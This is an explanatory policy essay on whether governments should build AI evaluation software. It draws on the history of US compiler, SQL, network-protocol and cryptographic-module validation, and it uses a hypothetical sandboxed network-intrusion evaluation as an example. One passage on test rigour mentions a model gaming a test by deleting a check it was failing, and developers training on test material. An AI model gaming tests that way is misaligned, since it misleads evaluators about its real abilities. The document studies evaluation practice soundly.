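# Should Governments Build and Maintain Their Own AI Evaluation Software?

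## What does it mean for a government to build AI evaluation software?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, with a stated rule for scoring. Testing at any scale needs software to give the model tasks, record what it does and score the result. In May 2024 the British government released its own evaluation software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as the first such platform from a state-backed body to be released for wider use. The United States has a testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include writing guidelines, making voluntary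 agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

Governments have tested other people's software since at least the 1970s. In 1974 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, published tests for FORTRAN compilers, the programs that translate FORTRAN code into instructions a machine can run. It has checked encryption products against a federal standard since 1977. Those programmes and their successors left a long record of what happens when a public body tests the products of a fast-moving industry, and much of that record should be relevant to AI.

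Deciding whether a government should build evaluation software involves about five separate decisions, which are easiest to tell apart by following a single evaluation from start to finish.

### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could break into a badly maintained office network. Someone first has to decide what "break into" means. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to begin by stating why they are testing. They then define the exact ability they want to measure and ask whether the test measures it, a property called construct validity. In this example, an official might decide that the model must start from an ordinary employee's login and reach the payroll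 file on a protected server without human help.

A task author then builds forty small imitation networks, each with its own weakness and a payroll file containing a random code. These forty tasks make up the test suite.

The evaluation harness is the reusable software around the suite. It sends the model its instructions, receives the command the model proposes, runs it, and returns the output, repeating this until the model submits a code or reaches its step limit. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no outside connection, so the model cannot damage a real network or look up the answers. The harness logs all of this. Much of the same harness would still work if the forty networks were replaced with four hundred chemistry questions.

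Scoring is trivial in this case because the code is either right or wrong. If the task were to write a plan of attack, a person or, more often now, a second language model would have to score the answer using a marking scheme. The International Network wants testers to compare the model's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

Running the test takes judgement. A clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak, so testers try different prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do. Evaluators call this capability elicitation. Testers must do it on tasks that don't count towards the reported score, or they will be tuning the model to the test. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments and 70 to 80 per cent of the suite for tuning, and keeping back 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. In a suite of forty networks,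 about ten would be kept back. The testers also need to record the model version, the company serving it, whether its safeguards were on, and the exact version of the test code. The company matters because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Somebody should also read the logs, in case the model found the payroll code in a file that the task author left there by mistake.

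If the model succeeds on five of the ten networks, and we treat those ten as a random sample of such networks, a standard 95 per cent interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Most real suites are larger, but the problem remains because a score on a fixed set of tasks is a different quantity from the chance of success on the next task of the same kind. NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 proposes a family of statistical models for handling this uncertainty and applies them to the results of 22 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Better statistics will narrow the range, but people will still have to judge whether 50 per cent is alarming, whether the imitation networks resemble real offices, and who should hear about the result.

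### Five jobs, and who holds them

The first job is setting the standard, which means deciding what to measure and what result is acceptable. The second is writing the harness. The third is writing the test suite and guarding it, because a model that has trained on the tasks will score higher than its ability warrants. The fourth is running the tests, and the fifth is judging and publishing the results.

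One organisation can hold all five jobs, but few programmes work that way. *Conformance Testing and Certification Model for Software Specifications* (Carnahan, Rosenthal and Skall) describes a model that NIST used to help industry groups start testing programmes. The model has separate roles for the buyer, the seller, the laboratory, the issuer of certificates and a board that settles disputes, and organisations may combine or split these roles as they like. In one example, the validation of cryptographic products, NIST wrote the tests and signed the certificates, while private laboratories did the testing. In another, a programme for testing digital drawings in aircraft maintenance manuals, NIST also wrote the tests but was handing the running of the programme to the airlines' trade association.

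The newer AI programmes divide the work in other ways. In its road map for the AITE programme, NIST (2026) invites some outsiders to submit unpublished datasets, each with a task to perform on it, and others to submit models. NIST scores the models in a closed environment and publishes a leaderboard. At its launch in July 2026, the programme had three tests and results from one model. The private company Scale produced DualChem, a chemistry test, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

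| Programme | Government's part | Other people's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, as outside testers use it | Writes the harness | Choose or write the tests, run them, judge the results | UK government |
| AITE | Scores, runs the tests, publishes | Supply the hidden data, the tasks and the models | NIST |
| DualChem | Partner, and intended user | Scale produces the test suite | FedScoop |
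| Cryptographic validation | Shares in writing the standard; writes the tests; accredits laboratories; issues certificates | Industry shares in writing the standard; private laboratories run the tests | Carnahan and colleagues |
| Airline graphics, after the handover | Wrote the test suite | Trade association owns the standard and oversees certificates; recognised laboratories run the tests | Carnahan and colleagues |

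A minister could truthfully describe any of these jobs as the government building tests. But an argument for the government writing tests may not support the government running them, and failure at one job is not necessarily a reason to avoid the others.

Publishing results is the easiest job to forget. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that when the White House settled the details of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August 2026, an official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. If a government shares its results with nobody outside, even excellent tests might be enough for its own security staff but won't help a hospital choosing between two models.

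### The vocabulary of product testing

The older programmes come with four terms that sound interchangeable and aren't.

Conformance testing means checking whether a product has the characteristics that a written standard requires. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) uses the example of a water pipe. The standard gives the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test method, and the tester puts a sample under that pressure to see whether it holds.

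In these programmes, validation means that an official body confirms, based on test evidence, that a product meets the standard. Fuel inspectors do something similar when they draw a measured quantity of fuel from a filling-station pump, compare it with the reading on the dial and put an official seal on the pump.

Certification is a written assurance, from someone independent of the maker, that a product meets its requirements. The ENERGY STAR label on a refrigerator is based on this kind of certification. An assurance from the maker itself is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps consider it suitable mainly where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. Certification and validation overlap a good deal in practice. For example, the National Bureau of Standards issued "certificates of validation" to products that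 passed its encryption tests.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to carry out a particular kind of test. The US workplace safety regulator, for instance, recognises and audits private laboratories that test power tools and extension leads, rather than testing every product itself.

The vocabulary of AI evaluation is not yet settled. AI researchers use "validate" to mean checking an automatic marker against human markers, which does not involve official approval. In August 2026, NIST was still asking the public, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI systems.

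### Testing against a standard and measuring a capability

Unlike most AI evaluations, the FORTRAN tests were based on a written standard, in which industry committees had already specified what a correct compiler does. The standard spells the square root function SQRT, so a compiler that requires SQROOT is wrong. Manufacturers who disagree about whether the arctangent function should return degrees or radians can check the standard. In NIST's *FORTRAN Test Programs*, John Cugini explains how the Bureau's Betty Holberton and Elizabeth Parker wrote programs that tested the language's features one after another, simplest first, each with a known correct output. An operator ran the same programs on every manufacturer's compiler and compared the outputs. The order of the tests helped to show which feature had caused a failure.

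Even when there was a standard, passing the tests did not prove that a product met it. Kemmerer (1988), in *Standards Conformance Testing*, called the method falsification testing. The tester looks for errors, and a single error shows that the product does not conform. If the tester finds none, either the product conforms or the tests weren't thorough enough. The official suite for the Pascal language had about 800 tests at the time and the one for Ada about 2,600, but neither could prove a compiler correct. Mathematical proof would have been better, but Kemmerer knew of no testing programme that could provide it.

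In the office network example, no committee has specified how well a language model should be able to break in. Each task has a right answer, but no document establishes that these forty tasks, rather than some other forty, measure that ability. The tester is estimating a quantity, much as an examiner estimates a pupil's grasp of mathematics, and choosing the tasks is part of making the estimate.

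Failures are also harder to interpret. A compiler that fails a sound test is at fault, but a model that fails to reach the payroll file may be unable to do it, or may have had a poor prompt, too few steps, or its safeguards on. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a genuine success shows that the model can do the task. Repeated failures are evidence that it can't only to the extent that one trusts the testers to have tried hard. This is uncomfortable for a public body, because "we found nothing" is the result that ministers and manufacturers will most want to quote.

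Carnahan and colleagues described part of this difficulty before large language models existed. They wrote that some specifications cannot be objectively tested, and that for these nobody can develop an accepted test method or guarantee repeatable results. They also warned against letting the test become the specification, so that manufacturers build to pass the test and neglect the standard behind it. Evaluators can detect this problem in a compiler by comparing it with the standard, but for most AI capabilities the test is the closest thing to a specification, so they have no separate standard to check against.

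The difference is one of degree. A government could write an AI requirement precise enough for conformance testing, for example that a model must refuse every request on a fixed list, and some AI testing may well develop in that direction. For now, even the methods are in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST says a further draft, on measuring how much a model helps a person carry out a task, is open for comment until February 2027.

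### Rigorous and current

Two criteria will serve for judging every programme, old or new.

A rigorous test is valid, repeatable and hard to game. Valid means that the score reflects the ability being tested, so a model that does well on the imitation networks should also do well on real ones. Repeatable means that a second competent team, with the same model and the same settings, gets the same result. For a compiler that can mean identical output, but for a language model it has to mean agreement within a stated margin. A language model's answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the provider groups requests on its machines. Gaming a test means passing it without demonstrating what it was meant to show. The developer may train the model on the test material, or the model may take a shortcut during the test, such as deleting a check it was failing.

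A test is current if it can still distinguish between the newest systems. Once every leading model reaches the payroll file every time, the suite can no longer rank them, and evaluators call it saturated. A suite also can't rank models if it is so hard that they all score zero.

Compiler testers kept their suite current mostly by revising it when a committee revised the language standard. An AI suite can become outdated even if nobody revises a standard, because the models improve. The two criteria also conflict. If the forty networks stay unchanged for five years, the scores will be comparable over that period, but quite possibly they will all be 100 per cent. Replacing the networks every six months can keep the suite hard, but each new set needs its own evidence that it measures the same ability as the last.

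## What happened to official test suites for compilers, databases and operating systems?

The US government tested commercial compilers for almost thirty years and gave up the work in 1997 and 1998. It began with COBOL, the language of most business programs at the time. The US Air Force had COBOL tests by July 1970, when its Electronic Systems Division issued the *User's Manual COBOL Compiler Validation System* (1970). By 1977 the testing office belonged to the Navy, where the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service wrote its *COBOL Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1977). By October 1986 the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, was signing the certificates, including a surviving *Certificate of Validation* (1986). NIST had the job by 1991. Four agencies held it in about twenty years, perhaps because none of them considered compiler testing its main business.

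By then NIST was listing other tested products, including compilers for Fortran, a language used in scientific computing, and Ada, which the Defense Department sponsored for weapons and other embedded systems. It also listed databases that used SQL, the standard language for querying them, and operating systems that followed POSIX, a standard modelled on Unix for the services an operating system offers to programs. NIST added C compilers a little later. Each of these technologies had a Federal Information Processing Standard, which specified the version federal agencies should buy.

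### How a compiler earned its certificate

Test writers worked through the language standard clause by clause. The contractor SofTech began the Ada tests around 1980 and named each test file after the section of the language manual that it checked. The compiler had to translate correct test programs properly and reject others that deliberately broke a rule, for example by storing text in a variable meant for numbers. A vendor that thought a test misread the standard could complain to a review body, and the testers withdrew tests that turned out to be faulty.

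Anyone could buy the COBOL, Fortran and Ada suites from a government document service, so a vendor could run all the tests privately and fix its compiler before the official attempt. The vendor then paid for a tester to come and watch that attempt. In 1996 one participant in an online discussion said a witnessed Ada test cost about $20,000. Brashear (1996), in *Re: Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards*, replied that some laboratories would do a simple case for $12,000 or less and that comparing prices was worthwhile. Vendors could choose among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

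NIST listed COBOL and Fortran compilers even if they failed some tests. Under the rules in *Validated Products List 1991 No. 4* (Kailey, 1991), the testers reported every failure, and the vendor had twelve months to correct them. If the same errors remained at the next test, NIST took the compiler off its list. In October 1991 the list showed known failures in COBOL compilers from Amdahl, Control Data and Hewlett-Packard, among others. An Ada compiler, by contrast, had to pass every applicable test to get a certificate.

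The testers also saved effort by trusting vendors about similar machines. For instance, Digital Equipment's COBOL compiler was tested on one model of VAX computer, and Digital certified that the results would be the same on dozens of other models. That was probably reasonable for machines designed to run the same programs, but it would be riskier for a language model that several companies serve.

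### What the certificate was worth

Vendors went through all this to sell to the federal government. An agency could reject a bid if the compiler lacked the required validation, or declare the vendor in default if it failed to deliver a conforming product. Michael Gorman, a consultant who had been secretary of the US committee for database standards since 1978, recalled in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* (2001) that no federal agency could buy a database system that had not passed the tests.

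The written rules were more flexible. When Kailey's list came out, an agency could accept "delayed validation", which required only a letter from NIST showing that the vendor had booked a test. NIST's *Ada* (1995), the revised federal standard for that language, gave buyers three validation options and advised them to look at the list first, so that they did not set deadlines that shut out competitors. The head of an agency could also waive the standard if following it would harm the agency's mission or cost it a great deal without offsetting savings elsewhere in government.

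Still, the arrangement worked well enough to validate many products. The quarterly Validated Products List could reach nearly 150 pages and close to 1,000 products, according to *Compiler validation used to be a big thing*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Besides compilers, the last edition of 1995, *Validated products list, 1995 no. 4* (Johnson and Himes, 1995), covered computer security, graphics, networking and the exchange of engineering data.

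### Certificates with an expiry date

A vendor normally had to repeat the test every twelve months. NIST could extend a certificate without retesting if the compiler had passed cleanly, the vendor confirmed in writing that it had changed nothing, and no new version of the suite had come out. The third condition mattered most for keeping tests current, because releasing a new suite ended the extensions on the old one.

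The best-documented changeover is Ada's. The first Ada standard dated from 1983 and its successor, Ada 95, won approval in January 1995. Ada Home's *Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC)* gives the timetable for the tests:

| Suite | Last date for testing with it | Its certificates expire |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11, for the old language | March 1997 | March 1998 |
| 2.0, for Ada 95 | March 1997 | March 1998 |
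| 2.1, with 376 more tests | Compulsory from March 1997 | No date given |

During the overlap, a vendor could use either of the two earlier suites. Federal purchasing rules followed the same schedule, allowing agencies to buy a compiler for the old language until March 1997 if no Ada 95 compiler was available. At least one vendor moved much faster than required. The Ada Joint Program Office's *Ada Validation Certificate* for Intermetrics, whose compiler produced code for a Raytheon weapons control computer, dates from October 1995, nine months after the new standard.

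This is about as orderly as updating a test can be. Everyone knew years ahead which suite would count and when, and no certificate suddenly became worthless. But the new suite became compulsory 26 months after the new standard, a delay that was tolerable only because the old standard had lasted twelve years. The Fortran suite on sale in 1991 still tested the language as a 1978 standard defined it, and there was no newer federal standard for it to test.

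### Why NIST stopped

On 8 April 1997, NIST published its *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997). Testing for SQL and for a military format for digital drawings would end on 1 July. NIST was considering ending its other validation services on 30 September and gave the public a month to comment. The comments had some effect, and in October it issued a *Notice of Delayed Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards* (1997), which allowed more time to find another organization to run the remaining services.

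| Service | End date in the April notice | End date in the October notice |
|---|---|---|
| SQL; military drawing format | 1 July 1997 | Already ended |
| POSIX | 30 September 1997 (proposed) | 31 December 1997 |
| COBOL, Fortran, C; airline drawing format | 30 September 1997 (proposed) | 30 September 1998, or sooner if others took over |

Both times, NIST explained that it had formed a new Information Technology Laboratory, which would concentrate on developing tests for emerging technologies "rather than the operation of software testing services". Agencies that still wanted validated products could specify their own testing. NIST put its test suites and procedures on the web, free to anyone who wanted to start a testing programme.

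Neither notice mentions money, but officials had talked about it the year before. Route Fifty's 1996 news report *NIST draws fire to plans to halt testing* cites ever-tightening budgets as part of the reason for the change. In the report, Mark Skall, who ran the conformance testing division, said it was "time to move on to more pertinent things".

The Shape of Code post gives a more economic explanation. NIST charged vendors for validation, but in the 1990s many computer manufacturers went out of business and Micro Focus came to dominate COBOL compilers. Eventually too few customers were left to cover the cost of the service.

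These explanations are compatible. An agency with a shrinking budget and falling fee income would naturally scrutinize a service that its managers already found dull. But without the fee records, it is hard to know how close the service came to covering its costs, and the economic explanation fits COBOL better than SQL. NIST closed SQL testing first, even though the SQL standard was still growing quickly and vendors were still paying for tests. A lack of customers doesn't explain that order, so I would put more weight on the change of mission in the case of SQL.

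### The objections

Gorman was the most persistent critic. He told Route Fifty in 1996 that writing an SQL test took two weeks and cost about $4,000, so recreating a suite of 300 would cost agencies $1.2 million. He also expected that people would alter their copies of the tests and that results from different places would no longer be comparable. He said certificates had reduced disputes over government contracts because a vendor could show its certificate. He wanted somebody in government to do the work, but it did not have to be NIST.

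The $1.2 million figure was a weak point in his case, because NIST gave the existing tests away and nobody had to recreate them. It was a better estimate of the cost of writing tests for features the committee had not yet standardised, where the existing tests were no help. His worry about altered copies was also sound, because NIST was offering a free test suite but not official results.

In a May 1996 article that the *Washington Post* did not print, Gorman pointed out that the two largest database vendors, with three quarters of the market, had not joined the protests. He suspected they were waiting for the tests to disappear before releasing features that would lock customers in. He had no proof, and his consulting clients included many of the smaller companies. But the vendors with the largest shares would probably care least about a certificate that made their products look interchangeable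 with everyone else's.

Gorman also cited a NIST-commissioned study, which found that a testing programme costing about $600,000 had saved about $35 million. Even if the study overstated the savings tenfold, the programme saved more than it cost. But the savings went to the agencies that bought databases, while NIST paid for the programme and staffed it. An agency in that position can rationally close a programme that saves the government money overall.

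### What happened to Ada

Ada testing had a different sponsor, the Defense Department's Ada Joint Program Office, which had promoted the language since December 1980. In 1997 the department dropped its rule that military programmers must use Ada, and its budget for the following year included no money for the office. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* reported that the office, which cost about $4 million a year, would close in late September 1998. A National Research Council report had recommended spending $15 million a year on Ada instead.

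Compiler validation passed to the Ada Resource Association, a consortium of companies that sold Ada compilers and tools. Lieutenant Colonel Drew Hamilton, who had headed the office for the first half of 1997, disliked the idea because he thought vendors would be badly placed to settle disputes among themselves.

The new scheme partly separated the vendors from the decision on whether their compilers passed. The Ada Conformity Assessment Authority oversees the testing and publishes the test suite and a searchable list of certified compilers, while separate laboratories run the tests. In December 1999 the scheme also got its own international standard, ISO's *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada* (1999), which sets requirements for the assessing organisation, its procedures and the tests. This gave a committee an external standard to which it could hold the vendors' association.

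The arrangement has lasted longer than the government's own Ada programme did. ISO confirmed the standard again in 2026. Revisions to the suite continued for more than twenty years. It was at version 2.1 when the government was preparing to leave and at version 4.1 by April 2021, according to *ACATS grading* (2021), the notes to a set of testing tools.

Formal certification has done less well. New certificates seem to have become rare after federal buyers stopped asking for them, and the suite is now more useful to compiler writers, who test their own work with it. They do not always use the latest version. GCC, a widely used free family of compilers, adopted version 2.5 in 2007 and still included it in 2021.

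The suite probably survived because of who uses Ada. *Compilers and Conformity*, from Ada's information service, AdaIC, lists aircraft controls, air traffic control, railways and satellites among the language's uses. If two compilers handled the same program differently, engineers working on these systems would have to check their safety evidence again, so they had a reason to want a common test after the government lost interest. I know of no public dispute that bears out Hamilton's worry, but there are few chances for one when a scheme issues few certificates.

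### Did SQL products drift apart?

No association took over SQL testing in the same way, so SQL is the best case for seeing what effect official testing had. In 1996 Gorman predicted that without official testing there would be fewer vendors, higher prices and more proprietary features, and in 2001 he checked whether this had happened.

Several vendors had left the standards committee, but Gorman accepted that he could not attribute this to the end of testing. He found nothing on prices because nobody he called had kept the records. He had better evidence on proprietary features. He surveyed vendors early in 2001 and found that most were adding features from the 1999 version of the standard, but that the great majority did not intend to follow the standard when they did so. He also thought the committee had let the compulsory core of the standard grow until only two or three vendors could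 implement all of it, because no large buyer was there to object.

Later evidence supports this. More than thirty years after SQL became an international standard, *How “Standard” is the SQL Standard?* by Guagliardo and Libkin reported that even simple statements using only standard features could run on one system and fail on another, or return different answers.

SQL products certainly differ, but it is much harder to say whether they differ because NIST stopped testing. Neither source measured the differences before and after 1997, and the official tests had always been limited. Nearly all vendors took them only at the lowest of the 1992 standard's three levels, so their more advanced features were not officially tested even at the programme's height. According to *Modern SQL*, the standard has since grown to five times its 1992 size. NIST would have had to expand its suite enormously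 to cover the additions, and nothing in the programme's history suggests that it would have had the money.

The market may also have stopped needing the tests. The Shape of Code post points out that validation mattered because there were many vendors, and many of them left out parts of a language or implemented them differently. Once most programmers use the same one or two compilers, their programs behave consistently whatever the standard requires. The two leading free C compilers have arguably become the de facto standard for that language. This makes official testing look somewhat redundant, though the post concedes that thorough checking against the written standard still takes a lot of expert labour and that, as far as its author knows, only commercial groups do it.

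I find this persuasive for COBOL and C but less so for databases, where many products still compete and behave differently. The standard was meant to make switching between them easier. A customer can reply that companies seldom switch databases, and that using only the standard features means giving up much of what a product can do. That may be true, but companies seldom switch partly because switching is so difficult.

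One consultant, Markus Winand, now does part of NIST's old job. His website, *Modern SQL*, shows which features ten database products support, and in 2026 it included versions released that year. It may well be more useful to a programmer choosing a feature than a certificate was. But it has no force in a government contract, and it depends on Winand continuing to maintain it.

### Testing against a standard that the market had left behind

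The government's network tests failed for another reason. In the late 1980s, computers could communicate under several competing sets of rules. The US government chose a family called OSI, designed by international standards bodies, and wrote it into a purchasing standard, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP). According to *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted the standard in February 1989 and required it for new network purchases from August 1990. A trade guide of the period, *GOSIP*, described the standard as forcing TCP/IP, the set of rules the internet runs on, out of use.

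NIST built a testing system to go with the mandate and kept public registers of approved laboratories, products that had passed, and test tools. It also wanted records of which products had worked together in practice. This was sensible because two products can each conform to a standard and still fail to communicate.

Network administrators kept using TCP/IP, which was familiar and easy to get. According to a history quoted in Purvy's *GOSIP & compliance* (2022), they could do this because the mandate covered what agencies bought and did not forbid them to run something else. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify OSI, allowed agencies to use internet standards, and made the testing voluntary. NIST's later advice to buyers included an assessment of how far the market had accepted each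 set of protocols.

The GOSIP tests may have been good, but they measured conformance to something most users did not want, and better test software would not have changed that. A government that builds AI evaluations runs a similar risk if it settles on one idea of what a dangerous or useful model looks like and ties purchasing to it. The early sign of trouble would be agencies buying what passed the test and using something else, as they did under GOSIP.

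### Who pays for upkeep

Vendors paid to have their products tested, and the government paid for most of the work of writing and revising the suites. This arrangement suited a market with dozens of vendors and a large buyer that required certificates. The suites were at risk if either condition changed, because testing fees did not cover the writing of new tests. The requirement to use Ada ended in 1997, and government funding for Ada ended almost immediately afterward.

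An AI testing service funded by fees from frontier model developers would start with only a handful of clients, roughly as many as the COBOL service had at the end, and would depend heavily on each of them. Fees could pay for AI tests only if buyers or a levy supplied a good part of the money.

The COBOL, Fortran and SQL test suites are still available, decades after NIST issued its last certificate for them. The current list of who had passed, which needed staff every quarter, disappeared, and so did the authority to settle disputes about what a test meant. New SQL tests also stopped, although the language kept growing.

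NIST could also hand over its suites by putting them on a website. An AI suite has to stay secret, so a government that wanted to give one up would have to find a trustee to guard it and pay that trustee to replace the tasks as models improved. A harness such as Inspect is much easier to give away, and in that respect is closer to the old compiler suites.

Whether the closures were a failure depends on the language. For COBOL and Fortran, the work was largely finished because the languages were stable, the vendors were few and the tests were free. The Ada handover succeeded for the tests but only partly for the certificates. NIST stopped testing SQL before the work was finished, while the standard was still expanding and even though NIST's own study had found benefits far above the cost.

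NIST said in 1997 that it was closing working test services in order to develop tests for emerging technologies. The same reasoning could eventually threaten a public AI programme. AI is an emerging technology now, and its rapid change may keep a research agency interested in testing it for longer than COBOL did. But much of the work will be routine, such as repairing broken tasks and rerunning old tests on new models, and NIST decided it should no longer do that kind of work.

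## How does government validation of cryptography work, and how well?

When NIST closed its other software testing programmes in the late 1990s, it kept the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which began in 1995. It still runs the CMVP with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and holds the keys. It can be a chip, a piece of software or a whole machine. In November 2026, NIST's list of modules in laboratory testing included ones for phones, routers, satellite links and a cockpit voice recorder.

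The programme probably survived because federal agencies must buy validated modules. Since 2002 the law has not let agency heads waive this requirement, as they once could for COBOL or Ada. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that many private companies and foreign governments want validation too. The CMVP is therefore a useful case of a testing programme with too many customers, whereas compiler testing ran short of them.

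### How NIST tests an algorithm

Before anyone looks at a cryptographic module as a whole, NIST checks that it carries out its algorithms correctly. A cryptographic algorithm is a published procedure, and most algorithms have exactly one correct output once the input and any key are fixed, so a computer can check all the results.

The product and a NIST server communicate through the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP). *ACVP KAS IFC SP800-56Br2* (Hammett, 2024) lists what the protocol covers, including logging in, agreeing on which functions the product has, and handling the test data. The server generates inputs for those functions, the product returns its answers, and the server compares them with its own.

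The SHA-256 algorithm, for example, turns a message of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. If the server sends the three letters "abc", a correct product returns 64 hexadecimal digits that begin with ba7816bf and end with f20015ad. The server compares this answer with the fingerprint it has computed itself, and the product fails the case if even one digit differs. Some programming mistakes show up only at particular message lengths, so the server sends messages of many lengths. It also makes the product feed its own fingerprints back in as new messages thousands of times, which gives a rare error more chances to appear.

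NIST doesn't have to keep this test secret. The server can generate fresh inputs for every session because it can work out the right answer to any of them, so a vendor gains nothing by memorising old ones. NIST even runs a demonstration server where vendors can practise. Very few AI evaluations have this advantage. Someone has to write each imitation office network by hand, for example, and it stops being a valid test once a developer has trained a model on it.

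Algorithm testing could be automated first because the standards were exact, the answers were short strings of digits, and NIST already had software that produced them. Engineers circulated a draft of the protocol through the IETF (2019), which develops internet standards, several years before NIST had a comparable system for whole modules.

### How a module gets its certificate

A product can encrypt data correctly and still leave the key where an attacker can read it. The current standard, FIPS 140-3, therefore covers the whole cryptographic module, including who may give it commands, how it stores and erases keys, what it does after an error, and how it resists physical tampering. The standard has four security levels, and vendors seek the lowest for many software modules.

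The vendor starts by hiring one of about 23 accredited laboratories. The laboratory reads the design documents, inspects the source code and operates the module. In one required test, the tester enters a key while logged in as a user with permission to enter keys, then logs in as a user without that permission, tries again and confirms that the module rejects the key.

The laboratory then sends the government its evidence and a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes what follows. NIST collects a fee, and its staff quickly check for obvious problems. The module waits for reviewers, who read the documents and send the laboratory a list of comments. The laboratory answers, sometimes after more testing, and this exchange continues until the reviewers are satisfied. After a final check, NIST issues a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

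The government reviewers are mostly judging a report about the product. They rely on the laboratory to have handled the product itself.

The sec-certs project, which grew out of research at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, keeps daily copies of NIST's lists. It is therefore possible to follow a single module through the process. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security chip shows at least 377 days between its first appearance on the list in May 2025 and its final check in June 2026:

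| Stage | Who had to act | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review to start | Government | 329 |
| Review | Government | 25 |
| Answering comments | Laboratory | 9 |
| Checking the answers | Government | 14 |
| Final check | Both | Less than 1 |

For this chip, almost nine tenths of the time passed before a reviewer started work. Answering comments took much longer for other modules, so these proportions don't hold in every case.

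### Why the review needed people

Celi and colleagues sorted the evidence for a module by what a tester has to do to obtain it. Some of it is in the vendor's documents, which a computer can check for required statements if all vendors structure their documents the same way. For other requirements, someone has to read the source code. The hardest requirements to automate are those for which a tester has to run the module and watch what happens.

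These have no equivalent of the "abc" test. A disk drive and a cloud service have different commands, users and ways to fail, so a tester has to work out how the same written requirement applies to each. At the higher levels, a tester may have to check whether a tamper-evident sticker can come off without leaving a mark. The automation project excluded physical tests like this one.

A submission may not make sense as a whole even if every item of evidence is in order. Celi and colleagues expect to keep a human reviewer partly to catch such cases, for example when a vendor submits a network switch as a software module.

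AI evaluation has a similar division. A program can mark the payroll task, but judging whether the test was fair is closer to module review. Even if a government completely automated the harness, the speed of its evaluations could still depend on how many people it had for the remaining work.

### The queue

Laboratory testing of a typical software module takes two to four months, but the whole process takes about a year, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation by an executive of the testing laboratory Lightship Security. Celi and colleagues say that testing and validation could previously take up to two years, and blame too few staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents.

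The change of standard from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 made the problem worse, although NIST allowed more than four years for it. According to an archived NIST timetable, from April 2022 the programme accepted reports under the old standard only if they did not extend a certificate's life, and existing certificates stayed active until 21 September 2026. By the spring of 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, a page by the consultancy Corsec. In May 2024, the wait for the government's part of the process reached 728 days.

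The programme had already proposed a shortcut in February 2024. Vendors that had submitted modules before 1 January could ask for an "interim validation", a shorter-lived certificate that relied more on the laboratory's work. Under the first plan, these certificates would last one year; a later version made it two. Corsec warned that agencies might not accept them. NIST planned to start processing requests in June 2024 and to take new ones until October. A year later, Lawlor concluded that the measure had not significantly shortened the wait.

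Lawlor estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme in the autumn of 2025, while the workload grew and resources shrank. They issued a total of seven validations in August and September. At that pace, clearing the 236 modules then on the government's list would have taken more than five years. In October a government shutdown sent home the staff who processed fees, although the reviewers kept working.

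The programme nevertheless told laboratories to expect a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by the middle of 2026. It planned to shorten the queue by doing "focused reviews" of some modules, such as software at the lowest security level.

The later counts come from NIST, FedRAMP (the programme that approves cloud services for federal use) and three collections of sec-certs copies: *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* and *FIPS 140 Implementations Under Test*.

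| Date | In laboratory testing | Submitted to the government | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 243 | 236 | Lawlor |
| July 2026, day not given | 234 | 285 | FedRAMP |
| 24 July 2026 | No figure | 244 | sec-certs |
| 18 August 2026 | 240 | 200 | sec-certs, sec-certs |
| 21 September 2026 | No figure | 202 | sec-certs |
| 28 and 30 November 2026 | 226 | 181 | NIST, NIST |

FedRAMP gave the total for July as 521, but its two figures add up to 519. It counted 285 submitted modules, while NIST's list had 244 later that month. Both counts may be right, because the list was shrinking by nearly two modules a day at the end of July, and at that rate it would have had about 285 at the start of the month.

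The laboratory column is a weaker measure of delay because NIST describes the laboratory list as a marketing service for vendors and doesn't know when a laboratory will finish a particular module. A few entries on the November list dated from March 2024.

The second column also mixes modules that are waiting with modules that people are working on. On 24 July, roughly 40 of the 244 were waiting for a review to start. On NIST's list of 30 November, only 13 were waiting, nine of which had joined the queue since 28 October. The other four had been waiting since 2025 and all came from the SK hynix group of companies, which suggests a problem specific to those products. The forecast that there would be no queue by mid-2026 was therefore roughly right, though a few months too early.

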